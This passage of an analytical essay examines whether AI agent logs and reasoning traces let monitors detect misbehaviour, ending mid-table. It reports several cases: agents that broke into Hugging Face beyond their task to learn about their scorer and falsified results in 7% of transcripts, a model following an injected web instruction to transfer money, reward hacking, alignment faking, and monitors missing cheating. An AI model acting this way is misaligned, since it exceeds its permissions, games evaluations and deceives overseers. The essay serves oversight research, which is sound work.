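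When the partner tells the robot to put the napkin on the fork, the robot repeats the instruction, asks itself what etiquette requires, and states that the napkin belongs on the plate. It then asks whether the partner really wants the napkin on the fork, and goes ahead if the answer is yes. With its inner speech switched off, the robot detects the same conflict but either does nothing or breaks the rule without asking.

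Pipitone and Chella ran 30 trials with the speech and 30 without, all with the same participant. Twenty trials in each set contained a problem, such as a breach of etiquette, a request for something already on the table, or a faulty robot part.

| Measure | With inner speech | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the participant judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
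| Average time to resolve a conflict | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Average time to start the action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

The talking robot succeeded more often, but unlike the silent one, it could also discuss a problem with its partner. A robot that skipped the soliloquy and only asked "Are you sure?" might have done as well, and much faster. A trial also counted as a success once the robot started the right routine, even if its gripper then dropped the napkin.

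Pipitone and Chella describe the speech as a sort of "explainable" log for people without technical knowledge. The partner could learn from it which rule the robot had applied, where it believed an object was, and what it was about to do. Most of the silent trials that the participant still judged transparent were simple ones, such as handing over a napkin, which needed little explanation. But the study measured transparency by one person's yes-or-no judgement of whether the robot's behaviour could be reproduced. Asking the participant to predict what the robot would do next would have been a better test of what they had learned from the speech.

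A larger experiment shows how easily a robot can seem to think aloud. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) describes how 51 people laid a virtual table with the robot Pepper on a tablet. The researchers wrote the robot's thoughts in advance and matched each one to an event, so that everyone would hear the same things. If a participant asked for the knife on the wrong side of the plate, the robot asked aloud whether the participant was testing it. If the participant insisted, the robot said, "I don't want to disappoint him", and moved the knife.

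Participants who heard these thoughts raised their ratings of the robot's lifelikeness and intelligence more than a control group that heard only its ordinary speech. Trust rose by about the same amount in both groups. The program had looked up the remark about disappointment in a table of sentences, though it sounds like a motive. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the remark is plausible but not faithful, and the ratings suggest that listeners respond to plausibility.

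In *Can agents talk about what they are doing?*, Seidita, Lanza and colleagues propose software agents that send messages to themselves before and after each action. A message can change the agent's own beliefs or goals, and the program also displays it on a screen for people to read. The designers still decide in advance what kinds of message an agent can send. The researchers try the idea in a small simulation in which three agents collect building materials for a fourth.

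### Goals and plans stored as text

Language models removed much of the need to write such messages by hand. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "language agent" to mean a system that combines a language model with files of sentences, which serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory and adds what it observes to a "memory stream". The model rates the importance of the memories, draws broader conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes.

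Anyone who opened Sam's files could read the goal and the plan behind the canvassing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are interpretable for this reason. For their argument to work, the files must be in English and must also affect what the agent does. In a language agent, the program gives the stored beliefs and goals to the model whenever it needs a plan, and then carries out the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that people, or even automated monitors less capable than the agent, could find a dangerous plan by reading the files and then disable the agent.

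They accept that nobody can read the network that turns Sam's goals into a plan. But they point out that neurons are just as hard to read, and we still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. They call forming a plan a "personal" process and the machinery beneath it "subpersonal", and claim only that the personal level is readable. The comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds, because readable reasons can be wrong, as they were when Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained why they had chosen a pair of stockings.

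A critic objected that English words in a file need not function as their ordinary meaning suggests. The critic imagined altering BabyAGI, a simple early agent that works through a list of tasks, so that it stored the opposite of every task and reversed it before acting. If its list read "Do not write a poem", the agent would write one. The two philosophers replied that their argument does not require the words to have their ordinary meanings. What a stored sentence does depends on the agent's architecture, so someone who knows the architecture can translate the sentence, in this case by reversing it.

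This answer works well for the poem example because the reversal happens in ordinary code, which a programmer can inspect. It is much weaker where a language model interprets the text, as happens with most of the text in a language agent. Suppose the travel assistant described earlier has the stored goal "Find the best flight for the user". A programmer could see from its code that this sentence goes into the planner's prompt, but which flights the planner ranks as "best" depends on the model's weights. If training has made the planner slightly favor promoted flights, the correct translation would have to include that bias. The programmer couldn't find it in the architecture and would have to test the planner on many requests or study the network itself, which is the work that readable files were supposed to make unnecessary.

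The architecture shows where each sentence goes, which helps a monitor, but it doesn't fully determine what effect the sentence has there. Labels on files and modules can also mislead a monitor, and researchers have found modules that do not do the job their labels describe.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether a very capable model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They argue that nobody tells the model that its text is steering an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term scheme only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could find it. Both arguments are now weaker. Developers now train models specifically to work as agents, and a prompt full of earlier plans and error messages would give a capable model good reason to infer that it was part of one. The model also wouldn't need to store a scheme if it could come up with the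 same one again each time it received a similar prompt.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply to evidence that a model's written reasoning can mislead has a similar weakness. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues, a hint in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried it. But an agent's prompt fills up with web pages, emails and users' opinions, and any of these could contain a hint.

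### What agent systems record now

Agents in 2025 and 2026 usually run in a loop much like the one in *Inner Monologue*. The model writes a message that may include a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search for flights on certain dates. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

Dubois and colleagues count many kinds of record as logs, but only the model's inputs and responses are almost always present. An agent's log may also show the files it changed and the network requests it made. Reasoning traces are available only for some models and some set-ups, so a log may show that an agent ran a command but not what the model wrote while deciding to run it.

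These logs can be enormous. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, an agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens on a single attempt at a cybersecurity puzzle. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find the attempts in which an agent had refused to continue, but they missed many refusals because the models worded them in so many different ways.

Records of memory vary more between systems. The Smallville agents store sentences, but Buckner also describes Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that saves successful sequences of actions as small programs. A reader would need to follow code as well as English to understand what Voyager has learned. A record of memory can also be incomplete if it includes only the memories that reached the prompt. In Smallville, the model's importance ratings help determine which memories do, so unless the system saves the ratings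 too, a reader cannot tell why one memory reached the planner and another did not.

Some people who build systems with several agents want more detailed logs. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 builders of such systems at one large technology company. One participant wanted audit logs that would let developers and users follow the communication between agents step by step. Another thought that developers needed this detail to isolate bugs, but that a summary would serve users better. The sample is too small to show how common either view is. Naik and colleagues also note that in any such system, it is hard to trace how agents influence one another, and an error by one can spread to the rest.

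A log of messages records what each agent sent and received, but usually not which messages made a difference. Suppose one agent sends another an outdated fare, and the second agent quotes it to a customer. If the second agent had also visited a web page with the same outdated fare, the log would contain two possible sources for the mistake but wouldn't show which one the agent relied on. Researchers tracing a failure through such a log therefore can't simply look up the step that caused it. Chalmers's reason logging would record a link from the fare the agent relied on to the fare it quoted, but ordinary agent logs don't.

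## What can comparing a log with the output reveal?

A monitor can detect that something has gone wrong by comparing the log with the output, even if the log doesn't record which message made a difference. This is fairly easy for a short exchange like the travel assistant's, but much harder when the log runs to millions of tokens or the monitor doesn't understand the subject.

### Four possible results

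The monitor first needs to decide whether to compare the output with the raw reasoning trace or only a summary. It then divides the output into separate claims and actions, and searches the log for entries that bear on each one. An entry may support a claim or contradict it, and some claims will have no entry. The monitor then has to check the log for anything important that the output leaves out. If it only checked the travel assistant's claims, it would never find the missing refund terms, because the message made no claim about refunds.

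The table applies this to the travel assistant, with only the departure time in the original message changed. The message now gives 17:25, although the planner chose the 11:40 flight.

| Result | Example | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The message and the search result both give a fare of £214. | The output agrees with the recorded work on this point. |
| Contradiction | The planner chose the 11:40 flight, but the message offers the 17:25. | The log or the output is wrong, or something changed after the last entry. |
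| Omission | The fare checker logged that the ticket is non-refundable, but the message doesn't mention it. | Part of the system had the information before the answer went out, and the user didn't get it. |
| No source | The message calls the airline punctual, but no entry mentions punctuality. | The log gives no grounds for the claim. |

Even when the log supports the message, the message can be wrong. If the search program had returned yesterday's fare, the log and the message would show the same wrong price, and the monitor could discover the error only by checking with the airline. A match also doesn't show whether the logged entry affected the message.

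A contradiction between the log and the output is a good reason to stop a payment before it goes through, but the monitor needs another record, such as the booking itself, to tell which of the two is wrong. A model that considers a pencil, then a candle, and finally answers "a coffee bean" in a long reasoning trace has not contradicted itself. The monitor should compare the answer with the model's final view in the trace and treat the earlier candidates as discarded.

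An omission, even a serious one, doesn't show that the system hid anything. The fare checker may have sent its warning only to the planner. In that case the writer couldn't have passed it on, and the fault lies in the design. If the writer did receive the warning, it may have left the warning out to keep the message short. To call the omission deceptive, the monitor would need more evidence, such as a line in the writer's trace about keeping the refund terms from the user.

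A missing source matters more if the log should have recorded it. If the scaffolding records every database query and the assistant quotes a fare with no query in the log, the fare can't have come from a fresh query. The monitor can then treat it as a guess or a memory from training. But the log doesn't record what the assistant learned in training, so the lack of an entry is much weaker evidence against its claim about punctuality.

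### What traces add to a record of actions

In its *Technical primer* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A record of actions is sometimes enough. If an agent deletes a file it had no permission to touch, the record of the deletion shows the violation. But other actions look the same whether or not something is wrong.

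A log can reveal why a model took an action when the output doesn't. Korbak and colleagues describe models that have written "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning traces. Someone had planted an instruction in a web page, and the models followed it as though it came from the user. The payment record alone might look like any other transfer. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have also written their intent openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

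Traces can also expose a problem before a model does anything harmful. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model pretends to have goals its developers would approve of, the trace often reflects the pretence. Other traces have exposed faults in developers' tests. A model may reach the right answer because it remembers the question from training, or fail because a tool is broken, and either way its score would be misleading. Some models write that they think they are in a test, which gives developers reason to doubt that the models would behave the same way in ordinary use.

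These examples show what a trace can contain, but not how often it helps. To measure that, researchers can give one monitor the actions alone and another the actions and the trace, and compare how many bad runs each catches. Both monitors need the same false-alarm rate, since a monitor could catch every bad run by flagging everything. Korbak and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that monitors with access to traces can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions. OpenAI researchers write in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the company has so far relied partly on reasoning traces to oversee its agents. They call monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

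Newer results are less uniform. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested several monitors on two sets of coding tasks, using models that researchers had rewarded for cheating. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest passes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, the trace improved detection on one set of tasks and worsened it on the other. A trace could worsen detection if it contained a persuasive excuse for the cheating. It could also make honest runs look more suspicious, so the monitor would need a higher threshold to stay within 2%.

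Haiku also did fairly well on one of these sets without the trace. It caught 86% of the cheating by gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, and 61% of the cheating by models further trained to have a particular character. Most of the gap came from differences in which tasks each model cheated on, rather than from the character training teaching models to cheat more subtly. A detection rate therefore partly measures how obvious the cheating was.

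The trace may also lack what the monitor is looking for. In a coding test from *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a nudge could lead a model to switch to a different software library. When a model switched, a monitor read its trace. The monitor detected the influence in 75% of these cases for OLMo, a small open model, and in 88% for the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The samples were small, but even at the higher rate, the monitor would miss about one switch in eight.

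A more capable monitor doesn't solve this. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised two detection scores (on a scale of 0 to 1) by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The monitor could recognise cheating when the trace was long and included a draft of the final answer. But on a judging task, the traces rarely discussed the bias the models had learned, and the stronger monitor caught no more cheating than the weaker one.

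Such gaps are most harmful when the output gives no sign of a problem. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A worrying trace is therefore better evidence than a harmless-looking one. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety if the model could have done the task without writing anything down, because the harmful reasoning may have taken place in the activations.

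### When the trace doesn't help the judge

A monitor may have all the relevant text and still reach the wrong verdict. Li and colleagues tested this by having three open language models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models, with access to the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

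On 59 tasks set aside for the test, the jury's grades for the smallest model, DeepSeek-14B, matched the human grades 42% of the time. Marking every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this rule on the other two models. It was far too lenient, marking only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required the jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jurors became too strict and accepted almost nothing as fully correct.

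One of the errors concerned a program that measured a piece of text, reserved memory for two copies of it, and then made the copies. DeepSeek-14B wrongly claimed that the program could reserve too little memory if the text contained extra end markers. The measuring and copying functions all stop at the same marker, so the copies would fit. All three jurors accepted the model's explanation, which was coherent, but two human reviewers rejected it because they knew how the functions worked.

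People also found the task hard, but they did better than the jury. Two people with the same material scored 0.56 for agreement with each other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better judges. Their jurors always had the trace, so the experiment can't show whether it helped or misled them, but it does show that a log which supports a mistaken output can make the mistake more credible.

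In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 multiple-choice questions. In one version of each question, the prompt stated that an expert favoured a wrong option, and the model chose that option 112 times. A monitor then had to identify whether the hint had changed the answer. Given the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, it classified all 22 test cases correctly, but it didn't need the trace to do so.

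A rule that looked only at the final answer would also get a perfect score. Every influenced case ended in the wrong option from the hint, and every other case ended in the correct one, so anyone with the answer key could sort them. A perfect score in such a test is therefore no evidence that the trace adds anything. To show that the trace helps, researchers need to report how well a monitor does without it.

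But a monitor in ordinary use won't have the correct answers. If a student asks a history question and gets a wrong answer, the answer alone doesn't show that a supposed expert's opinion swayed the model. In the cases Li and colleagues selected for closer study, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. A monitor could have used those mentions to decide which answers to check, though they would not prove that the model used the opinion as the trace described. In the other cases, the monitor would have had no such mention to go on.

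### How many alarms are correct

A monitor with a high detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms if bad runs are rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 50 are bad, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 good ones. It will raise 99.5 false alarms on average. The table compares a monitor that detects 95% of bad runs with one that detects 60%. The numbers are invented, and some are fractional because they are averages.

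| | 95% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 47.5 | 30 |
| Bad runs missed | 2.5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 23% |

Only 32% of the better monitor's alarms are correct, compared with 23% of the weaker one's, so someone who reviews the alarms may not notice much difference. The main benefit is in the runs that nobody reviews, which include 20 bad runs with the weaker monitor but only two or three with the better one.

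To make the alarms more trustworthy, the operators would do better to reduce the false-alarm rate. If the better monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good runs, about 83% of its alarms would be correct. At 2%, the rate *It's Just a Small Weapon* allowed, the share would fall to 19%. The share would also fall if misbehaviour were rarer. With 5 bad runs in 10,000 instead of 50, and a false-alarm rate of 1% again, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

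Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if having the model try again takes few resources, as with a flight search. But if a person needs an hour to investigate each alarm, the better monitor's 147 alarms would take nearly four working weeks. The detection rate may also be lower in use than in tests, especially if a model or an attacker is trying to evade the monitor.

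The same arithmetic applies to published rates of deception. Developers sometimes compare traces with answers and report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of answers as deceptive. If it detects 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the true rate is about 1.3%, and roughly half of the flagged answers are honest. Readers can make this correction only if the developer also publishes the monitor's error rates. The detection rate must also come from cases in which someone established the deception independently of the trace. Otherwise, both the reported rate and the test of the monitor would miss deception that left no sign in the trace.

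### Reading the logs after an incident

Monitors usually read logs to stop harm while a system is running. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also counts working out afterwards what happened in an incident as part of oversight. The largest public example began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

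The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission. They could therefore compare what an agent did with what it told other agents and with what it wrote while deciding.

The traces were especially useful for identifying the agents' motives. The agents were taking an automatically scored test of hacking skills, and many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They broke into a site where test materials might be stored. METR used an AI model to label the reasons in the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or records of earlier attempts (an agent could have both labels). When it had to pick one main motive,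 it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Someone who knew only about the break-in could reasonably have guessed that the agents wanted the answers.

The traces also showed that many agents put great effort into making their solutions look legitimate because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human detection. An investigator who saw only the actions might have concluded that the agents were hiding from people.

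Many of the agents wrote that the break-in was outside the scope of their task, so they had not simply misunderstood its limits. Some also questioned whether the break-in was ethical. One trace continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to use AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and they had no time to check the motive labels carefully. The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious submission a harmless-sounding description that clearly didn't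 match the trace, but the AI reader didn't explicitly say that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but had a different word recorded as its result. They found no larger or subtler falsifications, but those would have been harder to detect. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether a missing entry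 means that an agent did nothing or that the log is incomplete.

The agents made little effort to alter their reasoning traces, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR doesn't know why. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their traces, so the agents may never have learned to account for a reader. If so, their traces would be more candid than those of a model that had learned to expect a reader.

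Even a candid trace contains only the reasons the agent wrote down. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't query it, or change an agent's stated reason and run it again to see whether it still joined. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The logs support a fairly confident account of what the agents wrote about their aims, but a more tentative account of why they acted.

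### Who can make the comparison

The investigators could compare raw traces with actions because OpenAI had invited them in. They spent six days at its offices over three visits, and received fuller sets of transcripts after pointing out gaps in the earlier ones. The private version of their report contained more than 100 extracts from the raw traces, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators had to paraphrase the rest, and they marked places where they weren't sure what an agent had meant. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, but outside readers can't check this.

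This kind of access also depends on the goodwill of AI companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with these companies and that it considered whether its account might discourage others from inviting investigators. A company with more to hide could decline to share its logs.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to go further after future incidents and establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. This could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company's systems.

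Ordinary users usually see the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace, which is a poor substitute for the raw trace in the four-way comparison. If the company's software writes the summary for the same reader as the answer, it may leave out the same awkward details, and the summary will then seem to support the answer. A claim with no source in the summary may also have a good one in the raw trace. A user who finds a mismatch can report it, but only someone with the original text can tell whether the model or the summary caused it.

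Companies could show users the raw traces. Korbak and colleagues see a benefit, since users could spot and report problems, but don't recommend for or against it. Traces that look bad could embarrass a company or create legal trouble, and the company might respond by training its models to write safer-looking ones. Giving only auditors access to the traces, under confidentiality rules, would reduce that pressure, but far fewer people would be checking them.

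The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, says that technical and commercial pressures could end access to a model's reasoning. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends more research into how to preserve that access. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for capability.

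Record-keeping law gives outsiders only limited help. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the records must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

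The article doesn't mention reasoning traces. Software that screens job applications generally counts as high-risk, so its provider would have to make sure the software could log events. The log might record when the software processed an application, the model version, and the score. From this, an investigator could establish that the system rejected an applicant at 10:42, but might have no reasoning to compare with the explanation in the rejection letter.

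## What does it mean for a logged thought to cause an output?

An output causally depends on a log entry if a different entry would have led to a different output, or would have made the same output less likely. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume and to David Lewis, who set the puzzle about Karl. Researchers usually test for this dependence by intervention. They deliberately change one part of the process, keep the rest the same, and see what else changes.

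### Routes from the input to the output

Let X be the input, T the log and Y the output. X affects T, because the travel assistant's log would look different if the user had asked for a flight to Rome. T may then affect Y, if the writer relies on the planner's notes. But X may also affect Y through a bypass, meaning any route that carries information to the output without that information appearing in the log. For example, if the writer can read the user's original request as well as the planner's notes, a detail the planner left out can still shape the message.

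*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes several ways these routes can combine in a language model. In a "causal chain", the instructions shape the reasoning trace, and the trace alone determines the answer. With a "common cause", the instructions shape both the trace and the answer, but the trace has no effect on the answer. In "isolation", neither the instructions nor the trace affects the answer, perhaps because the model has memorised it. With "full connection", the instructions can shape the trace, and both can affect the answer. This is the default for a transformer, since attention lets the model draw on both the prompt and the trace when it produces the answer. Training determines how much it uses each, and *Correlation or Causation* (2025) concludes that real models most likely mix reasoning with explanation after the fact.

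### One hidden source for the log and the output

A common cause can make a log look much more informative than it is. Suppose the airline's database attaches a hidden score to every flight, and the planner and the writer both pick the flight with the highest score. The planner logs that it has chosen the 11:40, and then the writer recommends the 11:40. The log entry will come before the message and match it in every conversation, even if the writer never reads the log. If someone changes the entry to the 17:25 and the message still offers the 11:40, the match was due to the shared score.

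Something similar can happen inside a single model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes searching a model's activations, just before it starts its trace, for its answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with that direction. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the scores predicted the final answer well on most tasks (above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and pushing the activations along the direction flipped more than half of the answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for models' decisions about whether to use a tool. Pushing the activations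 flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models often justified the new decision in their traces.

These experiments show that one internal state can influence both the trace and the answer, but they don't rule out an effect of the trace on the answer. The researchers altered the activations before the model wrote its trace, so they may have changed the trace, which may then have changed the answer. To separate this route from a direct effect on the answer, they would have to alter the activations while holding the trace fixed.

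*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that even when researchers can read an answer early, the model might still prefer a different one at that point, and later steps might overturn the early answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could read the answers to easier questions from the activations well before the trace revealed them, but the gap was much smaller on harder questions.

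Even within one trace, only some steps may affect the output. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated, after each reasoning step, how likely the model was to give each possible answer. Models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before the trace ended, often in a single step. The remaining steps did not change the probability of that answer. A monitor reading a long trace may therefore read several pages that the model wrote after it had settled on its answer.

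### Total, direct and indirect effects

Dependence is a matter of degree, so researchers try to measure how much of an effect runs through the log. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and a hint in the prompt favours option B. Let P(x, t) be the probability that the model chooses B when the input is x and the log is t. Without the hint, the input is x₀ and the model writes a log T₀; with the hint, the input is x₁ and the log is T₁. The model may write a different log each time, so P(x, T₀) and P(x, T₁) are averages over many logs.

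Each log normally goes with its own input, but researchers can also insert a log from one condition into the other. This gives four combinations of input and log, shown here with invented numbers.

| | Unhinted log (T₀) | Hinted log (T₁) |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt (x₀) | 20% | 35% |
| Hint in the prompt (x₁) | 60% | 70% |

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines three effects that researchers can calculate from a table like this. The total effect is the difference in output between the two ordinary runs. The natural direct effect is the difference when the input changes but the log stays as it would have been without the change. The natural indirect effect is the difference when the input stays the same and only the log changes.

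| Effect | Formula | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Total | P(x₁, T₁) − P(x₀, T₀) | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Natural direct | P(x₁, T₀) − P(x₀, T₀) | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Natural indirect | P(x₀, T₁) − P(x₀, T₀) | 35 − 20 = 15 |

The hint makes the model 50 percentage points more likely to choose B, and 40 of those points remain when the model gets the hinted prompt with the unhinted log. The other 10 points are the effect of swapping in the hinted log while the hint is in the prompt, P(x₁, T₁) − P(x₁, T₀), or 70 − 60. But when the prompt has no hint, the same swap raises the probability of B by 15 points.

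The two figures differ because the hint and the log partly do the same work. Imagine 100 questions on which the model always gives the same answer under the same conditions, and on which neither the hint nor the hinted log ever turns it away from B. The simplest breakdown that fits the numbers is this:

| Questions | When the model chooses B |
|---|---|
| 20 | Always |
| 35 | Only if the prompt contains the hint |
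| 10 | Only if it gets the hinted log |
| 5 | If it gets either one |
| 30 | Never |

When the prompt has no hint, inserting the hinted log changes the answers to 15 questions, including 10 that change only with the log and 5 that change with either the log or the hint. When the prompt already contains the hint, those 5 answers have already changed, so inserting the log can change only the other 10.

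Adding 40 and 15 would count the 5 shared questions twice and give 55 points, more than the hint's total effect. Pearl shows that the sum is correct if one effect is measured with the hint's influence absent and the other with it present. The total is therefore 40 + 10 or 15 + 35, where 35 is the direct effect of the hint when the model has the hinted log. In a linear system, where influences add up, it would not matter which version researchers used.

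The same name can refer to either version. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the 15, but *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) uses that name for the version that would give 10 here. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) avoids the ambiguity by adding a subscript for the condition. A claim that a certain share of an effect "went through the log" is hard to interpret if the version isn't stated.

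Both of Pearl's effects can be zero even when the total effect is large. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which works for that patient only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because it does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, there is no natural indirect effect, but the patient recovers when taking both. A hint and a log can combine in the same way. The entry "Go with the professor's answer" is useless if the prompt doesn't name the professor's answer, and the professor's answer may have no effect if the log contains a decision to ignore it.

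Researchers can run a model under all four conditions, whereas doctors can rarely test the same patient both with and without a treatment. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this with three small models, using traces that didn't mention the hint according to an AI judge. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the hinted traces still measurably affected the answer after the researchers removed the hint from the prompt. But in a check against human labels, the judge found only 31% of the traces that did mention the hint, so some of the traces used in the test probably mentioned the professor.

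### When removing an entry changes nothing

The five questions for which either the hint or the log was enough are examples of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the usual test neither rock caused it to break.

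This kind of repetition is common in logs. The travel assistant's planner logs that the user wants no early start, but the writer also receives the user's request, which includes the same preference. If researchers delete only the planner's note, the writer still avoids the 06:10 departure. The same happens if they delete only the preference from the request. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that the assistant ignored the user's wishes. They would have to delete both the note and the preference in the request to see the message change.

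A backup can cause the same problem even if it is normally idle. Suppose the writer follows the planner's choice when there is one, and otherwise offers the cheapest flight after nine o'clock, which is also the 11:40. Deleting the planner's choice activates the backup and leaves the message unchanged, even though the writer had been following the planner. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller cites examples in language models, where one component takes over when researchers disable another. Lewis recognised that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

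It is less clear how often truly simultaneous causes hide each other in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in such models, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so removing one has at least a small effect. There is some evidence of parallel routes, however. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Dutta and colleagues, who found that models take a shortcut to the answer while also following the written steps, and that the two routes meet in the network's later layers.

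Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a possible cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. If researchers insert the note about early starts into a conversation in which the user never mentioned them, and the assistant then drops the 06:10, the note can change the recommendation. This doesn't prove that it did so in the original conversation. Testing every combination is also impractical, since a log with only 20 entries has more than a million possible sets of entries to remove.

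Tracing causes backwards through a log one link at a time is also risky. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a failed search might lead the planner to search again and find the fare it gives in its final message. Each step depends on the one before, but the message would have been the same if the first search had worked. Even if a log of the kind Chalmers calls reason logging records every link correctly, it could mislead someone who reads the whole chain as the reason for the output.

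### Dependence, faithfulness and monitorability

A log can affect the output without describing how the system reached it (faithfulness) or helping a monitor detect a particular behaviour (monitorability). Each of these three properties can hold without the other two. In these invented examples, the monitor wants to know whether an airline's paid promotion influenced the recommendation.

| What holds | The log | Why the other two fail |
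|---|---|---|
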